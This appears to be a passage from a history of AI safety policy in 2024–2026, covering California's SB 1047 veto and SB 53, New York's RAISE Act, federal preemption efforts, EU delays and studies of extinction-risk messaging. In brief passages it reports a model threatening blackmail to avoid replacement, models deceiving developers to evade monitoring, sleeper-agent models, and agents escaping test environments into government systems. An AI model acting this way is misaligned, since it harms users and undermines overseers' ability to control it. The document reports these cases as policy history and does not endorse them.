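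Some prominent Democrats opposed the bill, including former House speaker Nancy Pelosi. Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California's AI bill* (2024) reported that eight members of Congress from California urged a veto. One of them, Zoe Lofgren, thought the bill had "very little public safety benefit". The legislature still passed it in late August, by 48 to 16 in the Assembly and 30 to 9 in the Senate.

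According to Scott Alexander, safety advocates and AI companies had gone to the same parties in 2022. Now the advocates were publicly fighting three of the largest companies over SB 1047. In Astral Codex Ten's *SB 1047 Our Side of the Story*, Alexander pointed out that this was awkward for critics who had called the bill a plot by big AI companies to shut out smaller rivals. The companies' opposition is good evidence against that claim about this bill, though a licensing requirement might have appealed to them more.

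### Two polls with opposite results

In July 2024 a poll by the AI Policy Institute (AIPI), a group that campaigns for AI regulation, found that 59% of California voters supported SB 1047 and 20% opposed it, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Poll Shows Broad Popularity of CA SB1047 to Regulate AI* (2024). A month later the California Chamber of Commerce publicized a poll in which 28% supported the bill and 46% opposed it. The Chamber did not at first release the full questionnaire, but a reporter for The American Prospect obtained it.

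The wording explains much of the difference. Rosenblatt (2024), in *California Statewide Survey regarding AI*, first told respondents that AI might bring California $400 billion in investment and up to 11 million jobs within five years. The next question described a law that might make "small startup companies" pay tens of millions of dollars in fines for disobeying "state bureaucrats" and might drive companies out of the state. The question did not mention weapons, cyberattacks or any other reason for the bill, or that the bill applied only to models costing more than $100 million.

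AIPI then wrote a new questionnaire with Dean Ball, a researcher who was skeptical of AI regulation and had criticized the bill. Their question listed the bill's main requirements and gave an argument from each side. In AIPI's *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll*, 62% of respondents, including a majority of Republicans, supported the bill and 25% opposed it. Support was 34 points higher than in the Chamber's poll, which had questioned a similar number of likely voters in the same state five weeks earlier.

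The collaborative poll is much better evidence, but its later questions show that support could weaken. Supporters' lead fell from 37 points to 26 (54% to 28%) when respondents heard more of the arguments, and to 15 (48% to 33%) when they also heard which public figures were on each side. A well-funded campaign could probably have reduced it further, and the poll did not show how many Californians would vote against a governor because of a veto.

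### Newsom's veto

Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. But he argued that a law covering only the largest models might give the public a "false sense of security", because smaller, specialized models could be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored how people used a model, so strict standards would apply even to basic functions.

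Newsom's objection about size has some merit. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that competed with leading American ones and took far less than 10²⁶ operations to train. Alexander's answer to the objection was that nobody was asking California to regulate small models more strictly, and that opponents had spent months demanding the reverse. Newsom's later conduct supports Alexander. The law he signed exactly a year after the veto uses the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations, so this objection can hardly have been his main one.

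Alexander blamed wealthy technology investors, especially Ron Conway, who had helped Newsom survive a recall election in 2021. His account came from anonymous supporters of the bill and does not establish that a donor changed Newsom's mind. Newsom began his veto message by noting that California is home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, which suggests a more open motive, concern for the state's AI industry.

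### Washington repeals, Paris changes the subject

Donald Trump had campaigned on repealing Biden's executive order on AI, and he revoked it on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. American companies no longer had to tell the government when they used more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model. The reporting system had barely started, because the Commerce Department had proposed detailed rules only in September 2024 and never completed them. On January 23, Trump ordered his staff to write a plan for American dominance in AI.

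The French government hosted the next international summit in February, called it the AI Action Summit, and emphasized investment much more than safety. Vice President JD Vance told the delegates that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, and criticized Europe for excessive regulation. About sixty countries, including China and India, signed a declaration on "inclusive and sustainable" AI, but the United States and Britain declined. Britain said it declined because the declaration didn't sufficiently address global governance and national security, so its refusal was not simply a rejection of safety. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called the summit a missed opportunity.

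Days later Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The institute stopped working on bias and free speech but continued to test whether models could help make weapons or escape human control. In June the US Commerce Department turned its own institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which also kept testing models under voluntary agreements with companies.

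Trump's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, was likewise less hostile to safety work than Vance's speech had been. It was mainly about building data centers faster and removing regulations, but it also called for agencies to fund research on understanding and controlling AI systems, examine frontier models for national security risks, and strengthen the screening of synthetic DNA orders. It did not require AI companies to do anything before releasing a model. Dean Ball, by then at the White House, helped write the plan, and Anthropic publicly praised it.

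### Europe delays one part of its law and keeps another

The AI Act entered into force on August 1, 2024, but most of its duties were set to apply later, in stages. In July 2025, just before the duties for general-purpose models began, the European Commission published a code of practice that explains how to meet them. The code lists loss of control as one of four systemic risks that developers of the most powerful models must assess. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed it. Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

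By then, dozens of European business leaders were asking the Commission to pause the act for two years. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, from August 2026 to as late as December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into products such as machinery. European lawmakers adopted a delay in 2026 and trimmed some of the requirements.

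The delay did not apply to the main duties for general-purpose models, and the Commission gained the power to fine their developers in August 2026. Europe therefore postponed its protections for job applicants and borrowers but went ahead with the rules that mention loss of control, which is probably the opposite of what a reader of the Commission's original draft would have predicted.

### The ten-year ban that lost 99 to 1

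In May 2025, Republicans in the House of Representatives added a clause to a tax and spending bill that would have stopped states from enforcing AI laws for ten years. The House passed the bill by one vote. Supporters said that dozens of inconsistent state laws would burden companies and help China catch up.

Amodei accepted that motive but thought the ban "far too blunt an instrument", according to The Hill's *Anthropic CEO*. He argued that AI might change the world fundamentally within two years, and that the clause provided no federal rule to replace the state ones. He mentioned a recent test in which an Anthropic model threatened to reveal its user's affair when the user seemed about to replace it. He proposed a federal law requiring developers to publish their safety policies and test results.

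The ban was also unpopular. Common Sense Media's *New Poll Reveals Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban* found 59% of voters against it, with Republicans opposed by 50% to 31%. The group campaigns for children's safety online, and some of its questions reminded people of the dangers to children, which may have raised opposition.

On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the clause. Several senators who had backed the ban, including its main champion, Ted Cruz, joined the majority once it was clear they would lose, so the margin overstates the opposition. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, had negotiated a compromise with Cruz but abandoned it because she feared it would leave children and musicians unprotected. Many state officials objected to losing their powers. So extinction risk was a minor concern in the debate, but the vote left states free to pass laws about it.

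### What survived in California and New York

After his veto, Newsom convened a group of experts, including Fei-Fei Li, to recommend a better approach. Wiener based a new bill, SB 53, partly on their work. Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. The law firm Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) described it as the first frontier AI safety law in the country.

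New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) prohibited a large developer from releasing a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, as SB 1047 would have. Governor Kathy Hochul objected that the duties were not specific enough. City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025) reported that she offered to sign only if lawmakers replaced their text with California's, almost word for word. Lawmakers kept some of their text through negotiation. Hochul signed the act on December 19, 2025, and the agreed amendments on March 27, 2026. The amended act takes effect on January 1, 2027.

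| Provision | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | RAISE Act as passed in June 2025 | SB 53 (2025) | RAISE Act as amended in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training threshold for a frontier model | Over 10²⁶ operations and $100 million | Over 10²⁶ operations and $100 million | Over 10²⁶ operations | Over 10²⁶ operations |
| Who has the main duties | Anyone who trains such a model | Developers that have spent over $100 million on training such models | Developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue | Developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue |
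| Published safety plan | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ban on releasing a model at unreasonable risk | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Ability to shut the model down | Yes | No | No | No |
| Yearly outside audit | Yes | No | No | No |
| Time to report an incident | 72 hours | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Largest fine | 10% of training cost, then 30% | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

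*New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), by the law firm Cooley, lists audits and whistleblower protections among the provisions that New York's amendments removed, but the bill that legislators passed in June contained neither.

The biggest provision lost was the ban on unsafe releases. SB 53 lets a company release a model it expects to be dangerous if it follows its own published framework and does not lie about the risk. The fines are also small. The $1 million maximum equals about 75 minutes of Anthropic's revenue at its October 2025 rate of $7 billion a year. Both laws impose some duties on smaller frontier developers, but the main fines apply only to those with over $500 million in revenue, so a company that has raised billions from investors but sells nothing yet can avoid them. RAISE's sponsors had wanted to count training spending partly for this reason and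 partly because Chinese developers tend to have lower revenue.

The definition of a reportable incident also became narrower. SB 1047 would have required developers to report the theft of a model's weights within 72 hours if it clearly raised the risk of a catastrophe. SB 53 requires them to report a theft only if it results in death or injury (GovBuddy, *SB 53*, 2025).

In other respects, SB 53 addresses safety researchers' fears more directly than SB 1047 did. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes a model "evading the control" of its developer or user. Developers must report when a model deceives them to get around monitoring, if the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and makes a catastrophe materially more likely. Large developers must also assess the risk from models they use only internally and send the state a summary every three months. China's 2023 rules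 exempted such models.

California's law was thus a step toward Barnett's prediction that the United States would require sensible tests for deceptive AI by 2035. But it only requires companies to report deception they find, and doesn't require them to use tests that could find it.

New York's version is a little stricter than California's. Companies must explain "in detail" how they "handle" each risk, whereas SB 53 requires them to explain how they "approach" it. New York also requires them to report an incident once they have good reason to believe it has happened. According to DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which has long enforced cybersecurity rules, can write further regulations. Large developers must register with the office and pay its costs. Alex Bores, who sponsored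 the act in the State Assembly, said it proved SB 53 was "not the ceiling on AI safety".

### An order against the states

Trump tried again to stop such laws. After Republican leaders failed to add preemption to the annual defense bill, he signed an executive order on December 11, 2025, that called for a "minimally burdensome" national standard. In it, he directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that conflicted with this policy and threatened to withhold some federal money from states that had them. Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days later.

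A president cannot cancel a state law by executive order, so SB 53 and the RAISE Act would remain valid unless Congress or a court overrode them. Levi, Cruz Melendez and colleagues (2026), in *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law*, thought the Justice Department would probably sue. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025) noted that, in practice, the two states were meanwhile setting rules for the whole country. A developer can hardly train separate models for California and Texas, and anyone can read a safety plan published for Californians.

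### Why governments lost interest

Trump's election may well explain the repeal of Biden's order, but it doesn't explain the other retreats from regulation. Newsom, a Democrat, vetoed SB 1047 five weeks before the election. In Britain, the Labour Party won power in July 2024 after promising binding rules for the companies that build the most powerful models, but it had not introduced a bill by the end of 2025. The European Commission began loosening the AI Act under the same president who had proposed it.

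Rivalry with China affected all of them to some extent. DeepSeek's success convinced many politicians that the American lead was small, and opponents of regulation in Congress used the same argument about China that Alexander had described in 2022. Anthropic replied that selling advanced chips to China threatened the American lead far more than one state law for the largest companies. The administration's behavior gives this reply some support. On December 8, 2025, three days before ordering the attack on state laws, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its advanced H200 chips to Chinese customers. He would have been less likely to allow these sales if his main worry had been losing the race.

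The industry had also become richer and better organized. In August 2025 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, backed a new political fund with more than $100 million to support candidates who favored light regulation. By comparison, MIRI expected to spend $5.6 million on all its work in 2024. The industry's growing resources fit a 2023 warning by one of Barnett's critics that resistance would grow as AI became more profitable. But the ten-year ban failed overwhelmingly over concerns about children's safety and the powers of the states, even though large technology companies and investors had wanted it.

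Finally, AI had not caused a major disaster. By late 2025 hundreds of millions of people used chatbots every week, and few had seen one do anything worse than give bad advice, although there were lawsuits over teenagers' suicides. Sammy Martin had argued in 2023 that officials act once they see convincing evidence. Researchers had since collected much more evidence, including tests in which models blackmailed or deceived people. But the tests used artificial situations, and products that people liked drew attention away from the results. If Martin was right, officials need evidence that laboratory tests do not easily provide.

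### Was 2023 the high point?

Many safety researchers thought the best opportunity had passed. Fifteen months after Bletchley, the governments that met in Paris could not agree even on a vague declaration. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who follows AI policy closely, called the Paris meeting an "anti-safety summit". He thought the earlier summits had been perhaps the most promising route to international cooperation on safety, and that Paris had turned them against that goal.

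Among heads of government, the response to warnings about advanced AI appears to have peaked in 2023, at least through the end of 2025. The pattern is less clear for binding rules, because Europe's duties for frontier models and California's SB 53 both came later. But these rules were late relative to the technology. SB 53 requires roughly the same information as Biden's order, and Newsom signed it 23 months after Biden signed his. By then, AI agents could handle tasks about ten times as long, based on the seven-month doubling time in the *International AI Safety Report*. Federal rules had weakened in the meantime, contrary to Barnett's forecast.

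MIRI still thought that ordinary regulation was irrelevant. In December 2024, it wrote that an extinction-level catastrophe was "extremely likely" without an international effort to suspend frontier AI research (MIRI, 2024). Someone who accepts this has little reason to regret the defeat of SB 1047, which would not have suspended any research. Most of the bill's supporters were less pessimistic than MIRI and more disappointed. Some suggested allying with unions, actors and critics of present-day AI to demand a much broader law. Alexander, who would once have expected the left to refuse such an alliance, was surprised by how sympathetically socialist magazines had covered the bill.

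### The case for narrow laws

Ball urged safety advocates not to build that coalition. He thought it would turn them into a general movement against AI, full of people who disliked the technology and did not care about catastrophe. He suggested splitting SB 1047 into separate debates on audits, whistleblower protections and transparency, and expected an honest effort on any one of them to produce something sensible. SB 53 is close to what he recommended.

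There is also a technical argument for narrow laws. Under SB 1047, courts would have had to decide whether a developer had taken reasonable care and whether a risk was unreasonable, when nobody had reliable methods for measuring either. A company might have produced cautious paperwork without improving safety. When companies publish test results and incidents, regulators gain the experience they need to write stricter rules later, and a mistake in a transparency law does less damage. This argument is much like Barnett's advice to worry more about the quality of regulation than the quantity.

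SB 53 also turned companies' voluntary commitments into legal duties for every large developer, as Senator Scott Wiener's office explained. California can now fine a company that promised in Seoul to withhold a model above a certain level of risk, wrote that promise into its published framework, and then broke it. This gives the company at least one reason to keep its safeguards if competitors weaken theirs.

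SB 53 still lets a developer revise the limits in its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. A company under pressure from a rival could raise the level of risk it considers acceptable, explain why and release the model legally. SB 1047 would have given the attorney general grounds to go to court. Under SB 53, officials and the public would learn of the change, but stopping the release would require a new law. The time available to pass one would depend on how quickly the model could do harm.

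## How voters and lawmakers react when told of extinction risk directly, 2025

One of SB 1047's sponsors had organized the 2023 statement on extinction, but the bill defined critical harm in terms of weapons, cyberattacks and serious crimes committed by AI. Safety researchers often avoided talking about extinction directly. Many believed it would make them look like cranks, and that voters and officials would be more receptive to warnings about familiar dangers. During 2025 several groups tested this belief, some with experiments and others by using the word "extinction" with legislators.

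There is fairly good evidence that warnings of extinction motivate ordinary voters less than warnings of lost jobs, but much weaker evidence that they alienate voters. In Britain, more than a hundred lawmakers were willing to put their names to such a warning.

### The case for talking about jobs and children

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, November 2025) makes the fullest argument against leading with extinction. It begins with Google search data. Searches for "AI extinction" peaked when the extinction statement came out in May 2023, but even then they were rare, and the Bletchley summit hardly affected them. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until August 2025, when newspapers reported the suicide of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian whose family blamed ChatGPT. Searches for "AI suicide" then jumped, and searches for "AI regulation" rose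 too.

This shows that one boy's death interested the public more than a summit did. It is weaker evidence about how much people worry about extinction, because someone who worries that AI will kill everyone has little reason to search for "AI extinction".

Trippenbach and colleagues gave three psychological reasons why the message might fail. People avoid reminders of their own death, and according to terror management theory they defend themselves against such reminders by dismissing them. They underestimate exponential growth, so a forecast of AI rapidly improving itself feels unrealistic. They also pay more attention to things they can connect with their own lives, which is much easier with a lonely teenager than with a machine takeover. The paper acknowledges that nobody had tested these ideas on messages about AI. The first is doubtful even in other contexts, because Many Labs 4, a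 large replication project, failed to reproduce one of terror management theory's classic findings.

*The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, is also an awkward precedent for the paper's argument, because it frightened a huge audience and helped change the politics of nuclear weapons. The paper answers that viewers in 1983 had seen pictures of Hiroshima and many remembered the bombing of their own cities. That may be right, but if so, the obstacle is that AI has not yet destroyed anything comparable, rather than that people can't bear to think about death.

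The group's survey evidence came from about 10,000 people in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland, interviewed in June 2025. They ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment as a problem. When asked about AI specifically, 60% were concerned about its effect on relationships and 57% about its effect on jobs. But according to the paper itself, around 60% of people in various polls are also concerned about losing control of AI, which makes that stated concern about as common as the other two.

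The difference appeared when the researchers asked what would make people act. In October 2025 they showed 1,063 Americans 18 messages, three each on jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and extinction risk. Each question displayed four messages at random, and respondents picked the one most likely and the one least likely to make them do something such as sign a petition or contact their representative. Everyone answered 15 of these questions, so each person saw a given message about three times. A message scores well if people choose it as the best more often than as the worst. Jobs came first, children second and extinction last. (The paper's summary puts extinction last in every demographic group, but among people aged 18 to 24 it came fourth of six.)

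This method is good at ranking messages, because people can't approve of all of them. But it can't show whether a message works, because the study had no comparison group that saw no message. Suppose that 10% of people would sign a petition without any message, 30% after hearing about extinction and 40% after hearing about jobs. Extinction would rank below jobs even though it tripled the number of signatures. It would rank in the same place if it cut signatures to 5%. Each theme also had only three messages, so one badly received line about an AI therapist dragged down the whole mental health theme, and different sentences about extinction might have done somewhat better or worse.

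Social Change Lab, a British research group, ran a randomized trial with 3,467 British adults and published the results in March 2026. Participants read about a harm from AI, and the researchers then measured how willing they were to act. Environmental damage motivated people most. On an index that set its score at 100, job losses scored 58, damage to relationships 38 and human extinction 14. More than a quarter of the participants signed a real petition for AI regulation, so at least some were not just being agreeable. Job losses ranked first in the American study but did only moderately well in the British one. Extinction ranked last in both, which is hard to dismiss as an accident of method.

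Both studies measured people's reactions within minutes of reading a few sentences. They don't show how people react when they hear the same warning for years from scientists they trust, or whether someone who signs a petition about water use will still care when a legislature votes on frontier models.

In experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, the Zurich political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi found that reading about existential risk made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about AI's immediate harms. They were testing a warning from critics of the 2023 pause letter that talk of extinction would distract the public from people AI was already hurting. The experiments measured only short-term effects.

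### Would concrete worries lead to the right laws?

Trippenbach and colleagues still thought extinction risk was important, but they wanted campaigners to rouse people over jobs and children, then direct the resulting pressure toward rules that would also help with catastrophic risks. A law written in response to suicides linked to chatbots might require testing before release, independent audits, liability for harm and protection for whistleblowers, all of which safety researchers already want. They suggested starting with two groups that total about 51 million people in the five countries. People in the first group like technology but fear for their jobs. Those in the second are older, better off and socially progressive, and they reliably vote and sign petitions.

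They admitted that the plan could get no further than age limits and parental controls. It could also produce regulators with too narrow a focus. China's chatbot tests, for example, look mostly for forbidden political content. An American agency set up to protect teenagers might likewise become excellent at spotting chatbots that encourage self-harm but have neither the staff nor the authority to examine a model that a company uses only internally. Still, expanding an agency that already has inspectors and legal powers is easier than creating a new one.

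### What British lawmakers signed

In late 2024, ControlAI, a nonprofit that wants governments to prohibit superintelligence, began contacting British parliamentarians, mostly without introductions, and asking them to support a statement about extinction. Staffers and MPs who saw an early version told the group that "nobody will add their name" to a statement that mentioned extinction, and Leticia García Martínez, who led the meetings, sometimes believed them.

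By mid-May 2025 the group had briefed more than 70 members of the House of Commons, the House of Lords and the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. One in three signed, according to *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (García Martínez, 2025). Most of those briefed had used ChatGPT for small tasks and knew little else about AI. One staffer thought it was "only good for chicken recipes, and not even very good ones". One parliamentarian was confident that a company's board would stop any AI that posed unacceptable risks, since "that is what boards are for". Several said they usually heard from technology companies about AI's benefits and were glad to hear from somebody else.

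The campaign then sped up, as early supporters introduced colleagues and new supporters felt less exposed because others had already signed. García Martínez reported in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* that by February 2026 the group had given 140 first briefings and had more than 100 supporters. Party made less difference to the meetings than she had expected. After one lawmaker interrupted her to ask, "Alright, but what can I do about it?", she brought up practical next steps much earlier in meetings.

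lgonza's *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach* gives the most detailed count. By May 5, 2026, 125 lawmakers had signed, 93 of them at Westminster and 32 in the other legislatures. Of the lawmakers who had a meeting and were not already supporters, about 48.5% signed afterward. At that rate, the little over 160 meetings would account for fewer than 80 signatures, so a large minority probably signed without a briefing, perhaps because a colleague or constituent had asked them to. In August 2026, ControlAI's *Superintelligent AI* still put the British total at over 125. It also reported that more than 30 Canadian lawmakers had signed and that the group had briefed over 400 lawmakers in Britain, Canada, Germany and the United States.

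These numbers show that the prediction that nobody would sign was wrong. They are less informative about how a typical lawmaker would react, because a politician who finds the subject ridiculous can ignore the invitation, and nobody has published how many did. All the figures come from ControlAI or its allies, including lgonza, who disclosed belonging to a group that works with ControlAI. García Martínez did guard against flattery by counting signatures and introductions instead of compliments, since parliamentarians are too polite to call a meeting a waste of time.

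Signing the statement took some nerve, but it did not commit lawmakers to a ban. They could accept its first sentence without personally expecting extinction, since it reports, correctly, that Nobel laureates, AI scientists and company heads have called extinction risk a global priority. But they also endorsed the claim that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security", and asked the government to introduce the binding regulation of the most powerful AI that Labour had promised before the 2024 election.

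García Martínez expected that if she simply asserted that AI could cause human extinction, lawmakers would ask how, and she had little authority to convince them. So she handed them the 2023 statement and let them find Geoffrey Hinton, Sam Altman and Bill Gates among the signatories. The message that worked in Parliament was therefore both frank and backed by famous people. A voter who reads one anonymous sentence in a survey sees no such backing, which may partly explain why the results of the experiments and the briefings seem to conflict.

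### From signatures to bills

ControlAI's 125 signatures can be compared with the support other British campaigns have won. Zero Hour, which campaigns for a climate and nature bill, took about five and a half years to win the support of 246 parliamentarians, or 45 a year. ControlAI gathered signatures about twice as fast, on a subject few parliamentarians had heard of. But about 47 of its signatories were MPs, or 7% of the 650 in the House of Commons, while Friends of the Earth's Big Ask campaign, which began in 2005, got 412 MPs to sign a motion for a climate law. Around 200,000 people wrote to their representatives as part of that campaign, and within 18 months the government had announced a bill.

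Some of the statement's supporters also pushed for legislation. In March 2026 Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, proposed an amendment to a cybersecurity bill that would let a minister order the shutdown of data centers or AI systems in an emergency. On September 8 he introduced a bill, drafted by ControlAI, to prohibit superintelligence. More than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, then asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support the bill and seek an international agreement (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). Their request was far stronger than the original statement, yet nearly as many MPs and peers backed it.

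The government replied that the bill was not the right approach. Bills of this kind very rarely become law because Parliament gives them so little time, as Pinsent Masons pointed out in *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*. Similar proposals existed in the United States by then, and *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) linked them to growing fears of AI escaping human control.

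In October, however, the British government proposed its own addition to the cybersecurity bill that Sobel had tried to amend. Smith (2026) reported in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* that the addition would give ministers broad powers to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. A month later, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed the lack of a "power to stop" among the gaps in British law. Its report, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), gives prominence to recent incidents in which AI agents broke out of test environments and got into government systems. Those incidents would have alarmed Parliament even without ControlAI's briefings, though members who already understood the subject may have reacted faster.

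### Candor with officials

In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (June 2025), Nate Soares of MIRI urged people to state their real beliefs loudly and often, "even (and perhaps especially)" if they worked in AI policy. Many of his colleagues expected a bad reception, but Soares suspected that many people were mistaking their own discomfort at saying something strange for evidence that it would go over badly. He argued that listeners pick up on embarrassment. If an advocate treats the idea that AI may kill everyone as shameful, the official they are speaking to will too, and the advocate will conclude that the message doesn't work.

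Some readers agreed, including one who regretted having been so cautious. Others doubted that many advocates were hiding their views, since an honest person who puts the risk at 25% will sound less certain than Soares. One warned against acting as though a belief were obvious when it isn't obvious to the audience. ControlAI's results fit Soares's theory, but nobody has compared how similar offices respond to confident and hesitant advocates, so it remains a plausible guess.

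The day before Soares's post appeared, members of a House of Representatives committee brought up loss of control without much prompting at a hearing on competition with China. Raja Krishnamoorthi, an Illinois Democrat, warned of "a rogue AI army" and played a clip that he said came from *The Matrix*, though Zvi Mowshowitz's *Congress Asks Better Questions* says it didn't. Krishnamoorthi was also working on a bill that would require AGI to be aligned with human values, although nobody knows how to ensure this.

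Neal Dunn, a Florida Republican, asked about the test in which an Anthropic model tried blackmail, and about "sleeper agents", models that behave normally until something triggers them. When Jack Clark, Anthropic's head of policy, responded by talking about safety testing, Dunn said, "I'm not sure I feel a lot better". Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, worried that AI systems would soon do their own research and development. Jill Tokuda, a Hawaii Democrat, raised superintelligence, but too little time was left for any witness to respond. At the Senate hearing in May 2023, Gary Marcus had complained that the long-term risks had hardly come up. Two years later, members of both parties were raising them at a hearing on another subject.

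But these members already took the danger seriously, so the hearing is little evidence of how a skeptical colleague would react. Most of the discussion was still about beating China. Ritchie Torres, a New York Democrat, predicted that the first country to reach superintelligence would set the rules for the rest of the world. Safety researchers had once kept quiet because they feared publicity would set off this kind of race, and they had reason to worry. Ashley Hinson, an Iowa Republican, seemed more concerned about who was giving the warning than about the warning itself. She questioned Clark about Anthropic employees' past ties to the Biden administration and to Open Philanthropy, a major funder of AI safety.

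### A bestseller and a call for a ban

Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky stated the extinction risk directly in the title of their September 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which became a *New York Times* bestseller. Former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke and several retired national security officials praised it. Reviews were divided. *The Guardian*'s reviewer recommended the book, while *New Scientist*'s found its argument superficially appealing but fatally flawed.

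Trippenbach and colleagues thought a message this stark would catch the public's attention and then provoke most people into dismissing it. The book did catch attention. Sales can't show whether most people dismissed the message, because people who buy such a book are unusually willing to think about the subject, and even a bestseller reaches only a small fraction of voters. The reception does show that respectable people could endorse the book in public without any obvious harm to their reputations.

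On October 22 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific consensus that it can be done "safely and controllably". This went well beyond the institute's 2023 letter, which had asked for a six-month pause. Yoshua Bengio, who had signed that letter, signed the new statement too, as did Geoffrey Hinton, who had not signed the letter. Other early signatories included Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, retired admiral Mike Mullen, and Prince Harry and his wife Meghan. More than 100,000 people had signed by the end of the year. The heads of the leading AI companies, three of whom had signed the 2023 statement on extinction, did not sign.

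Alongside the statement, the institute released a poll of 2,000 American adults. It found that 64% thought superhuman AI should not be developed until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never be developed, and that only 5% favored fast development without regulation. The 64% combines people who want a permanent ban with people who only want proof of safety first, and few respondents would say they want an unsafe superintelligence. The 5% is more informative, because fast development without regulation was close to what American companies were then doing.

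### Where experts and the public differ

A Gallup survey from the spring of 2025 is better evidence because it asked about a tradeoff. In it, 80% of Americans wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, and only 9% preferred faster development with fewer rules. In September 2026, Quinnipiac found similarly broad support for safety standards. But the Gallup question did not mention extinction, and its reference to "data security" attracts support from people whose main concern is identity theft.

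Pew Research Center asked whether the growing use of AI in daily life made people more excited or more concerned. In June 2025, 50% were more concerned and 10% more excited, with most of the rest equally both. Pew had put similar questions to 1,013 AI experts and more than 5,000 other Americans in 2024, and published the comparison in April 2025:

| Pew Research Center, 2024 interviews | AI experts | US adults |
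|---|---|---|
| AI will have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years | 56% | 17% |
| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 15% | 51% |
| More worried that government will regulate too little than too much | 56% | 58% |

Experts were far more hopeful about AI than the public but just as likely to worry that regulation would be too weak, so support for rules was not limited to frightened people outside the field.

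A larger survey, reported in *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), found a similar gap between researchers and the public over AI's benefits. It collected answers in the summer of 2024 from 4,260 people who had recently published on AI. Of these, 87% thought AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks, compared with 57% of the British public in a 2023 survey. Fewer than 1% of the researchers thought AI could not improve people's lives, compared with 36% of the public. But when choosing possible harms from a list, both groups put disinformation, use of data without consent, and cybercrime at the top.

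The survey also asked researchers an open-ended question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Only 3.4% named existential risk. Malicious use came first at 10.6%, followed by misuse, misinformation and jobs. O'Donovan and colleagues saw this as a corrective to the attention extinction gets in the media and policy.

The 3.4% is a little misleading by itself, because the survey team counted worries about "alignment and control" (4.0%) and "disempowerment" (1.0%) separately. Some answers fell under several headings, but up to 8.4% of researchers may have named some version of losing control, comparable to the 7.1% who named jobs. The team also asked researchers for their single greatest worry, not how likely they thought it was. When Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023, the median respondent put the chance of extinction or something similarly bad at 5%. Someone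 can believe that and still worry more about fraud, which is already happening. Only about 5% of the people O'Donovan's team invited completed the survey, and they answered before OpenAI released its first reasoning model, so opinions may have changed a good deal since.

Even with these adjustments, most AI researchers in 2024, like most other people, were mainly concerned about something other than extinction. This complicates ControlAI's briefings to lawmakers, which rely on the authority of Hinton, Bengio and the company heads. A lawmaker who checks with an AI researcher at the local university will probably hear about scams and misinformation instead.

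## Stronger models and emergency controls, January to August 2026

The Trump administration began 2026 still trying to remove rules on AI. In March it published a framework for Congress that, according to Reason (2026), would override state laws on AI development and protect developers from penalties when other people use their models to break the law. Even Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, urged governments to "impose the least burden necessary" and to intervene only where the evidence was good, in a January essay discussed in *How to Handle “The Adolescence of Technology” Like Adults* (Frazier, 2026). By July, however, the administration had forced two Anthropic models off the market and delayed the full release of one from OpenAI.

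### What Claude Mythos Preview could do

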